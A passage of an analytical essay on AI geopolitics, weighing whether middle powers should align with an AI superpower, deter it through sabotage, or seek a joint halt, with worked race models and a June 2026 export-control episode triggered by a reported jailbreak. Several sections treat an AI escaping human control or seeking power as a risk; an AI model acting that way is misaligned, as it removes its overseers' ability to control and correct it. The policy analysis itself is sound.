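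They think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI harms middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they want governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. But waiting for certainty also has risks. Taiwan, for example, would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

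The size of the premium also affects how much independence a state should be willing to trade. A state can get most of what it needs without a patron if open models are nearly as good as the best ones. The worse open models are, the more valuable access becomes, and the more leverage the patron gains from being able to withhold it. A middle power therefore has the most reason to seek a bargain when good terms are hardest to get, unless it controls something the patron cannot replace.

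The United Arab Emirates bargained from a strong position when it joined Stargate, but weaker countries may also have reason to align with a superpower. Chatham House thinks alignment suits countries that face serious security threats or lack technical capacity, because they can get advanced AI quickly without paying to develop it. Later, however, a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. It may also have to adopt the superpower's standards and values against its own preferences, and it loses access to technology and markets in the rival bloc. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower "will remain both willing and able to provide access".

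To improve the odds, it advises governments to write down each side's obligations, the access they can count on, the rules for their data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. It also advises governments to use their assets to win concessions when they align, since the assets are worth most then, and to keep enough engineers at home to check foreign systems and make it possible to leave if the terms get worse. In Lake's theory, too, a subordinate is better protected if it can leave.

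Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at Carnegie, wants much closer integration with American AI. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot realistically expect to shape frontier development in the United States and China, and that safety advocates in middle powers would do better to help their own countries deploy AI well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the goal as a supply chain across the whole alliance, with the United States and its allies each doing what they are good at. He said American laboratories would also benefit, because they want financing, data and ways into established industries.

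A later essay by Leicht, *Alliance Engine*, applies the idea to manufacturing. Caffarra (2026), who opposes the plan, summarises it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. European governments would encourage manufacturers to form joint ventures with American laboratories, subsidise them and relax the rules on industrial data. The Americans would supply the models and the Europeans the data and expertise. Leicht expects allies with factories to get a share of the growth and to "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". Neither side could safely break the bargain if each needed the other.

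### The cut-off of June 2026

The US government tested that assumption, apparently by accident, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had just announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. The next day a well-known figure published what he said was a "jailbreak" for Fable, a way around the safeguards that keep a model from giving dangerous answers.

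On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to order Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because customers of all nationalities used the same cloud service and Anthropic had no practical way to shut out only the foreigners. It switched both models off worldwide that night (Stanciuc, 2026). By several accounts, the government had never before aimed an export control at particular AI models.

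The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

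The government reversed the order in stages. Two weeks after the shutdown, it let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the US government, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026)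 reported.

Washington probably did not intend the order to pressure its allies. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the shutdown, Leicht (2026) calls the allies "collateral damage" of a domestic decision and says officials used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) agrees that the order was a hasty response to the jailbreak. Reiners thinks European fears of a deliberate "kill switch" are overblown, because the White House could coerce its allies in ways that did less damage to American companies.

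The motive makes little difference to a foreign ministry or hospital that loses a model overnight. In Lake's account, a dominant state penalises subordinates that disobey, but in this case allies that had done nothing wrong lost access. The first organisations to get Mythos back were American, which is some evidence that Washington will put domestic users first in an emergency, though the episode lasted less than three weeks.

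The European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, later that month. France had dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration, and his main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and AI models. Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal promise of access.

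The shutdown made Leicht less confident about integration. He still considered mutual dependence the "best shot" for America's allies, but concluded that economic incentives could not reliably bind the current administration. If American policy stayed that volatile and frontier AI proved as important as it seemed, allied democracies might have to build their own frontier AI, which he estimated would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that these democracies first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models.

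### Leverage or vassalage

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks Europe would be foolish to accept even the original bargain. She thinks industrial AI may well be a good path for Europe, but that Europe should run it on its own infrastructure. In her view, Leicht's version would only extend Europe's dependence from the cloud to the factory, which she calls vassalage.

Caffarra (2026) makes her economic argument in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She argues that the value of a partnership goes mainly to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. Before a manufacturer signs with an AI supplier, it can choose among several models. Afterwards, the supplier's model may have absorbed the manufacturer's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices, and production may depend on the supplier's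 computers, so the manufacturer has no real alternative. Caffarra does not expect a contract to protect the manufacturer, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

Suppose a factory would gain €100 million a year from an American model and €80 million from an open-weight one. Before the factory commits, the American supplier can charge at most €20 million a year more than the open-weight model costs. If switching after integration would cost the factory €50 million in lost production, that limit rises to €70 million for the year. If a government bans the open-weight alternative, the supplier can charge still more.

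Leicht answers that the laboratory would lose something too, since it would need the factory's data, business and expertise. Caffarra replies that Europeans once expected fair terms from American digital platforms because app stores need apps and search engines need websites. But with two app stores and two million apps, no single developer had much leverage. The same could happen to thousands of manufacturers that each negotiate with one of a few AI companies. Governments would have more leverage if they bargained on behalf of a whole industry, and competition among the laboratories could also keep prices down.

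Reiners does not discuss Leicht's plan, but he partly answers the wider fear of dependence. The US government wants its allies to build on American technology so that they do not turn to Chinese suppliers, and fear of another cut-off undermines that aim. It therefore has its own reason to guarantee access, and Reiners urges it to do so. He says that open-weight Chinese models perform comparably to American ones at much lower cost, and that Europe may find them irresistible despite its growing worries about the security of Chinese technology.

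Caffarra also cites open-weight models as evidence that Europe need not give up anything for American ones. Open-weight models also strengthen a weaker state's bargaining position, but only if it can switch to them. Chatham House suggests that governments require the systems they buy to work with several suppliers, which in the example would reduce the €50 million cost of leaving. Deep integration would raise that cost. Under Leicht's plan, European industry would therefore give up some of its existing leverage in the hope that American dependence on its factories will replace it.

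### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that sides with one superpower in a race for superintelligence could lose far more than money. Amadori and colleagues call this choice the "Vassal's Wager", and its success depends on four conditions. The last is the superpower's good faith, which the middle power cannot enforce.

Even if each of the four conditions is more likely than not to hold, the chance that all four hold may be below 50%. The chances below are only illustrative, and each is conditional on the conditions above it holding.

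| Condition | Chance that it holds | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The patron builds superintelligence first | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| It keeps control of its AI | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| It avoids a major war | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| It respects the client's independence | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The client therefore has about a 30 percent chance of getting what it hoped for. Better terms would mainly improve the odds of the last condition, that the patron acts in good faith. If a treaty raised those odds from 60 to 90 percent, the client's overall chance would rise to about 45 percent. Even if the patron were certain to keep its word, the overall chance would be only 50 percent. The client might also demand a say over safety, but few middle powers have enough leverage to get one.

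The conditions can also conflict. Amadori and colleagues expect a laggard to attack if it can see that it will otherwise lose everything. A client that chooses a patron with a large and obvious lead because it looks safest may therefore be joining the side that the laggard has most reason to attack. If the client hosts the patron's data centres or makes its chips, it could become a target itself.

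The wager may still be worthwhile at a 30 percent chance, because staying neutral has risks too. An AI that escaped human control would threaten neutral countries as much as allies, and a major war might spread to them. Suppose that these two dangers are equally likely whatever the middle power does, and that a victorious rival would subjugate the loser's clients. If the world avoids both dangers, an ally has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of keeping its independence. Allying is then the better way to stay independent only if a neutral country's chance of being left alone by the winner, whichever side wins, is below 42 percent.

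The wager is also less drastic if AI progress stalls before AI can automate most AI research. Amadori and colleagues find that case harder to predict, and they warn that middle powers could still lose much of their influence through automation by foreign companies. But the patron would probably still need its allies' factories, bases and markets, which the allies could withhold if it broke its promises.

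## The case for refusing and seeking deterrence or a joint halt

Every bargain in the previous section depends on the stronger state choosing to keep it, and opponents of submission think no government should stake its survival on that choice. They start from realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by the lack of any authority above states. Unlike a citizen, who can take a broken contract to court, a state that has given up its means of defence has no one to appeal to if the state it obeys breaks its word.

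How much a state would lose by submitting depends on what AI can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, cripple other countries' infrastructure with cyberweapons, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have a decisive advantage, and its rivals would not have even that last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

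In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about their own survival. Such a state considers being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction. In the calculation used earlier, that sets the value of subjection, *v*, at 0, so even a dangerous race is better than submission. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he said, than to risk the end of mankind.

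Katzke and Futerman think a state can avoid this choice, because a joint halt would protect it from both conquest and extinction. Other opponents of submission propose that states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI programme, or that weaker states pool their strength.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They have reason to do so because the AI could escape control and endanger them, or remain under control and be used to dominate them. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively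 easy to sabotage.

The sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, states would tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

A country that is behind in AI can threaten sabotage without matching the leader's AI or trusting its promises. But it has to know what the leader's laboratories are doing, have weapons that can stop them, and convince the leader that it would use those weapons despite the risk of retaliation. Few middle powers could do all three against the United States or China, whereas submission requires none of them.

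The threat also needs a clear red line, and AI progress doesn't offer an obvious one. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step, and no one has settled which step would count as a bid for dominance. If states set the line too low, they might attack ordinary commercial work, and if they set it too high, they might act too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves count setting escalation thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

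Both governments must also understand the line in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe that their rivals see frontier AI as a mortal danger or a route to dominance, and would act on that view. A government that regards AI as an ordinary industry might ignore the warnings. The philosophers recall a phrase from nuclear security, that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

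They also worry about what happens when the milder forms of sabotage stop working. AI developers will probably tighten their security, perhaps with the help of AIs that find and fix bugs, and even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with them in wartime. If only missiles were left, one side might fire on a country with nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed that a data centre there was training the most advanced AI yet. This mistake would be more likely if the other side had begun to hide its work.

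An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the nuclear analogy. It argues that if the first side to build AGI wins outright, each has an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other can. The two countries are then in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it. This is a serious objection to any threat to retaliate after one side has won. It has less force against MAIM, in which rivals would stop the project before anyone had won, though they would have to act in time.

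Even successful deterrence might work only for a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until developers no longer need huge data centres that a rival can watch and attack. Researchers could use that time to work on controlling AI, but states that threaten each other might train their AIs to defeat an enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they leave open whether states should try deterrence.

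A supporter of submission would add that if a laggard tried sabotage and failed, it would face a leader that was still ahead and now had a grievance against it. But the ability to sabotage also helps a state that wants to negotiate, because the leader has more reason to offer good terms to a country that could wreck its programme.

### The race as a trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to.

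*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. To benefit from winning, a state would have to avoid a war with its rival, keep control of the AI, and stop the few people in charge of it from taking over the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state that understood these dangers would give up its own project if it were confident that its rival had done the same.

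Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and then correcting them.

| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers and doubts | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
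| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, racing is always better, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 2 to 0 if it doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a two-sided race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone, because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the value of joint restraint, because cooperation would reduce the remaining risks. With the revised payoffs, a state should hold back if its rival does.

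They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the numbers help show how much trust a halt would need. Let *p* be the chance a state gives to its rival holding back. With the final payoffs, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back if *p* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman give joint restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a two-sided race 1 and being left behind 0, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. With the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspection can be far from perfect and still make a halt possible.

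*The Manhattan Trap* gives another, less encouraging example, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if an agreement brought the chance of Chinese development below 10 percent. If the United States saw a 50 percent chance of losing control, it could accept any chance of Chinese development below 50 percent. A government that is more confident in its own safety methods will therefore demand more proof that its rival has stopped.

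The physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the contest a suicide race, thinks it would be crazy for either country to build AGI while nobody has a convincing plan for controlling it. He thinks this is true even for people who fear permanent dictatorship much more than extinction. He says each country could instead develop powerful "tool" AI and require companies to show that a system is controllable before they release it. Critics reply that people could use such tools to build the systems that the rules forbid. A government that believed it could control AGI would also have no reason to agree with him.

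A state can try to guess whether its rival will race, but it can also influence that choice. A government that starts racing might persuade its rival to do the same. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing even now, although they think the heavy use of AI in AI engineering might be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If they are right about China, a state can refuse to submit without having to race.

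### Verifying and enforcing a halt

Katzke and Futerman do not propose to control all AI. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose a state's military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are most likely to succeed when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition.

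*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a joint halt to building superintelligence is feasible, because such a project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy would depend on superintelligence before anyone had built it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features in chips could provide further evidence of violations. States could also keep the computers that train frontier models apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would not need to see the military ones.

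This assumes that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary frontier development. That may be difficult, since companies build ever larger general-purpose models for paying customers, and a model made for office work may also be good at AI research. Katzke and Futerman accept that telling them apart would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. They also question whether states would accept the monitoring that a halt requires.

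Researchers disagree about enforcement too. Katzke and Futerman think that fear that a breach might cause a war could be enough to deter cheating, once leaders understood the danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would punish cheating, for example with severe economic sanctions, but they acknowledge that few concrete proposals are strong enough to work on major powers.

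A halt might therefore depend on the threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could provide time and cooperation could make better use of it, unless the threats caused so much hostility that cooperation broke down. Eric Schmidt, one of the three creators of MAIM, also showed interest in arms control in an essay he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 with the historian Niall Ferguson and the researcher Lisa Klaassen. According to a Chinese version of the essay, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they think limits on models with dangerous abilities in cyberattack or biological design could ease the rivalry, though states would find compliance hard to monitor.

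Rendall and colleagues propose sharing safety research, which requires much less trust. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could likewise share safety research without inspections or a treaty, and Rendall and colleagues would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. This would improve the odds that whoever first built a superintelligence knew how to control it, though it would not stop a race.

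### Coalitions of middle powers

A middle power can rarely deter a superpower or persuade it to halt AI development by offering to hold back in return, but it can look for partners. Brookings argues that middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology by working together.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, proposes small groups of states whose strengths complement one another as a "third path" between submission and complete self-reliance. Siyi Liu, who works on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, thinks no country can build the whole AI supply chain at home. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies, for example, each specialise in a different part of the photonics supply chain for advanced AI chips. Countries can also have unexpected leverage. China is the largest source of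 raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon it used.

Members of such a coalition could keep different rules and technical systems while aiming for the same level of security and accountability, which Liu calls functional equivalence. They could then bargain as a group, and none would depend on a single patron. Liu expects this "balanced interdependence" to deter coercion by a superpower.

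One of Liu's own cases shows how a coalition could lose its leverage. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Liu presents this as a warning against using trade as a weapon, but a coalition that threatened to withhold its chips or machines might lead Washington or Beijing to do the same. The coalition would have the most leverage before it had to carry out its threat. The group in her photonics example also includes an American company, so it could not easily act against the United States.

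A country can submit on its own, but a coalition needs its members to stay loyal when a superpower offers one of them a better deal. It also needs lasting leverage, and several writers doubt that middle powers have enough. *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (Tewari, 2026) describes them as structurally dependent on a great-power order that they criticise but cannot shape. The liberal order once gave them a place in coalitions and some part in setting norms, in exchange for their military and diplomatic support.

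In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their position worse. He was writing just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that November. He found the summit both inconsequential and chilling because they agreed on nothing significant. That outcome is also discouraging for a joint halt, which the same governments would have to negotiate.

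If Rachman is right, middle powers need to organise before their dependence deepens. But even successful coalitions would mainly protect their members from coercion. They would not stop the United States and China from racing, or protect anyone from an AI that had escaped control.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is also trying to bring the superpowers into an agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister had a wider aim and was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies that includes both the United States and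 China.

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
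- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has also offered other countries the help of AISI, which is to publish details of possible international standards for the G20 to discuss.

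The first guardrail could amount to a halt, though none of the guardrails mentions one. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI says current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The first guardrail, taken literally, would therefore require a government to stop such systems until better methods existed, though a government could also read it loosely, sign the compact and carry on as before.

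The compact would give countries some protection without requiring them to accept anyone's authority, but the two states with the most to give up would have to agree to it. It may also come late, since the Manchester summit is not until November 2027, although Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

### Whether a state can afford to wait

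Supporters of submission can answer that all these alternatives depend on other governments, and that any of them might fail or come after the race is over. A country that is behind can close its own programme without waiting for others to agree.

Submission, like a joint halt, would require inspectors, because the leader would want proof that the laggard had stopped, although they would have to inspect only one side. The laggard would also have to trust the leader more than it would under a joint halt. If one party to a joint halt cheats, the other can restart its own programme, but a state that has submitted may have nothing left to restart.

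A state also has reason to try for a halt before submitting, unless the delay would be harmful. If it fails to get a halt, it may still be able to submit, but once it has submitted, it has little to offer in exchange for one.

The earlier calculation can be extended to show how harmful the delay would have to be. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a successful halt leaves a state safe and independent, which is worth 1. If the halt fails because the rival cheats, the rival wins after a rushed programme with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and the state ends up in subjection anyway, which is worth 0.8*v*. Submitting at once is worth 0.9*v*, as before.

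| Value of subjection after submitting at once | Value of subjection after a failed halt | Trying for a halt is better if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 59% |

If a state would face the same terms of subjection whether it submitted early or held out, a halt is worth trying even when it will probably fail, and even if the state thinks subjection nearly as good as independence. In the last row, the winner imposes much harsher terms on a state that held out, so a halt is worth trying only if it is more likely than not to succeed. The argument for submitting early therefore depends largely on getting better terms. Those terms are worth having only if the leader keeps to them, and a state that submitted early would have no surer way to enforce them than one that submitted late.

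## Whether standing down makes AI development safer

The argument for submission assumes that a leader without a close rival would take more care. In the first calculation, submission could be worthwhile only because it halved the risk of catastrophe. No state has stood down from an AI race, so nobody can measure the effect directly. Researchers have studied it with mathematical models and simple race games, and AI companies have recently provided some evidence by announcing how far they will slow down.

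### How a close rival makes a leader cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

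Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as disaster. (1 − *e* therefore plays the part of *v*, the value of subjection, in the earlier calculations.)

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing first place. If it chooses safety *s* and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the runner-up prefers to overtake if *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

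With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If the runner-up withdraws and the next rival is 0.6 behind, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75.

| Distance to the nearest rival | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 or more | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0% |
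| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

How much one state's withdrawal helps therefore depends on how far behind the next rival is. If another rival is close behind the one that leaves, as in the second row, the leader can hardly relax. A state in third place or lower, such as a middle power, makes no difference by withdrawing, because the leader was not responding to it.

The last row shows that halving enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead, and nobody has to withdraw. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. A leader that promised to treat the loser well, and was believed, could be more careful even if the laggard kept its programme.

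The leader also has to know that its rival has left the race. If it suspects that the laggard is still working in secret, it will keep its safety near the old level, so a state that stands down should want inspectors to confirm that its laboratories have closed. While a race continues, openness can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that learning about rivals can lower the risk if states discover that they are far apart, or raise it if they discover that they are close. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

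In the version of the Armstrong model where each team knows only its own capability, having fewer teams can increase the risk. Weak teams take the most risks, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With an enmity of 0.5, and with capability mattering much more than cutting corners, the formula gives a risk of about 0.9 percent for three teams and 2.1 percent for two. This happens only in races that are already fairly safe.

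A more serious weakness is that the only drawback of safety in this model is slower development. A leader with no rival has no reason to hurry, so it always chooses complete safety. A real developer also wants revenue and scientific credit, and it may not know how to make a superintelligence safe however long it waits.

### When the leader stays as reckless as before

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A state that pauses puts safety first and avoids this risk. It can still win, but is much less likely to, so a pause in this model is milder than a complete withdrawal.

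If the leader is racing, the laggard does better to pause when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](*e*^*B* − 1)*P* − 1

In this formula, *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity. The other symbols are:

- *C*, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- *s*, the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85;
- *W*, the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1 (a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 losing costs it everything);
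- *P*, the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, which is 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability;
- σ, uncertainty about the technology, which makes a given lead count for less;
- *B*, the advantage from racing while the other side pauses, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ.

With a lead of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and *P* is about 0.73. If losing the race is worth nothing to the laggard, it should pause only if *C* is at least 13.4, which means that losing control would be more than thirteen times as bad as a safe win would be good. If *W* is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 3.3. At both thresholds, losing safely is worth about 0.93 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1.

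The threshold is high because a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 13.9 percent. It lowers the laggard's chance of winning from 27 percent to 8 percent, but the leader will probably win and still cuts as many corners as before. If the laggard withdrew completely, the leader would be certain to win and the risk would be 15 percent again.

The model therefore leaves out the main benefit that supporters claim for standing down, that the leader would respond by taking more care. The table uses the model's equations to show how much that response would matter. It compares complete withdrawal by the laggard with a race, for different levels of risk in the leader's programme after the withdrawal.

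| Leader's risk of losing control after the laggard withdraws | Withdrawal is better if *C* is above (*W* = 1) | Withdrawal is better if *C* is above (*W* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | never | never |
| 14% | 22.9 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0 |

If the leader cuts its risk of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent, withdrawal is worthwhile for a laggard that would lose everything, provided it considers catastrophe at least about five times as bad as victory is good. If the leader cuts the risk by only one percentage point, hardly any government would find withdrawal worthwhile.

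Roussel and colleagues also calculate that, in the example where the loser loses everything, the leader should pause at a *C* of 4.3 or more, even if the laggard keeps racing. This is far below the laggard's threshold of 13.4, because the leader can slow down and still have a fair chance of winning. If both governments agreed that *C* was above 13.4, the leader would already have good reason to stop. So a laggard has reason to stop alone only if the leader is less worried about losing control, or fails to act on its worries.

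If the leader is further ahead, with a lead of 0.3, it does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still does better to race if *C* is below about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". All the danger now comes from the laggard, which has an 18 percent chance of overtaking the careful leader, creating a nearly 3 percent risk of catastrophe. If the laggard stood down, that risk would disappear.

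Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban. They acknowledge that they treat each country as a single decision-maker and assume that the race ends when one side builds superintelligence. The loser might instead keep going and build its own, perhaps less safely. A laggard that had closed its programme would at least not add this danger.

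### Sharing technology to keep a laggard out

Both of these models treat the race as a single decision. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) instead model two states that choose in every period whether to do research. Research sometimes yields a discovery, which may be "transformative AI" that benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research also sometimes causes a failure that hurts both states.

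In this model, the leader can offer a deal: the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either side breaks the deal, they return to racing permanently.

The deal makes development safer because only one state is trying out new technology, which halves the expected number of failures in each period. The laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, but they expect a leader facing less competition to be under less pressure to cut corners on it.

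Paying the laggard to stay out of the race, instead of sharing technology with it, runs into a version of the commitment problem. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind until it could no longer usefully race, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume research shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it begins. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard never loses the ability to return to the race.

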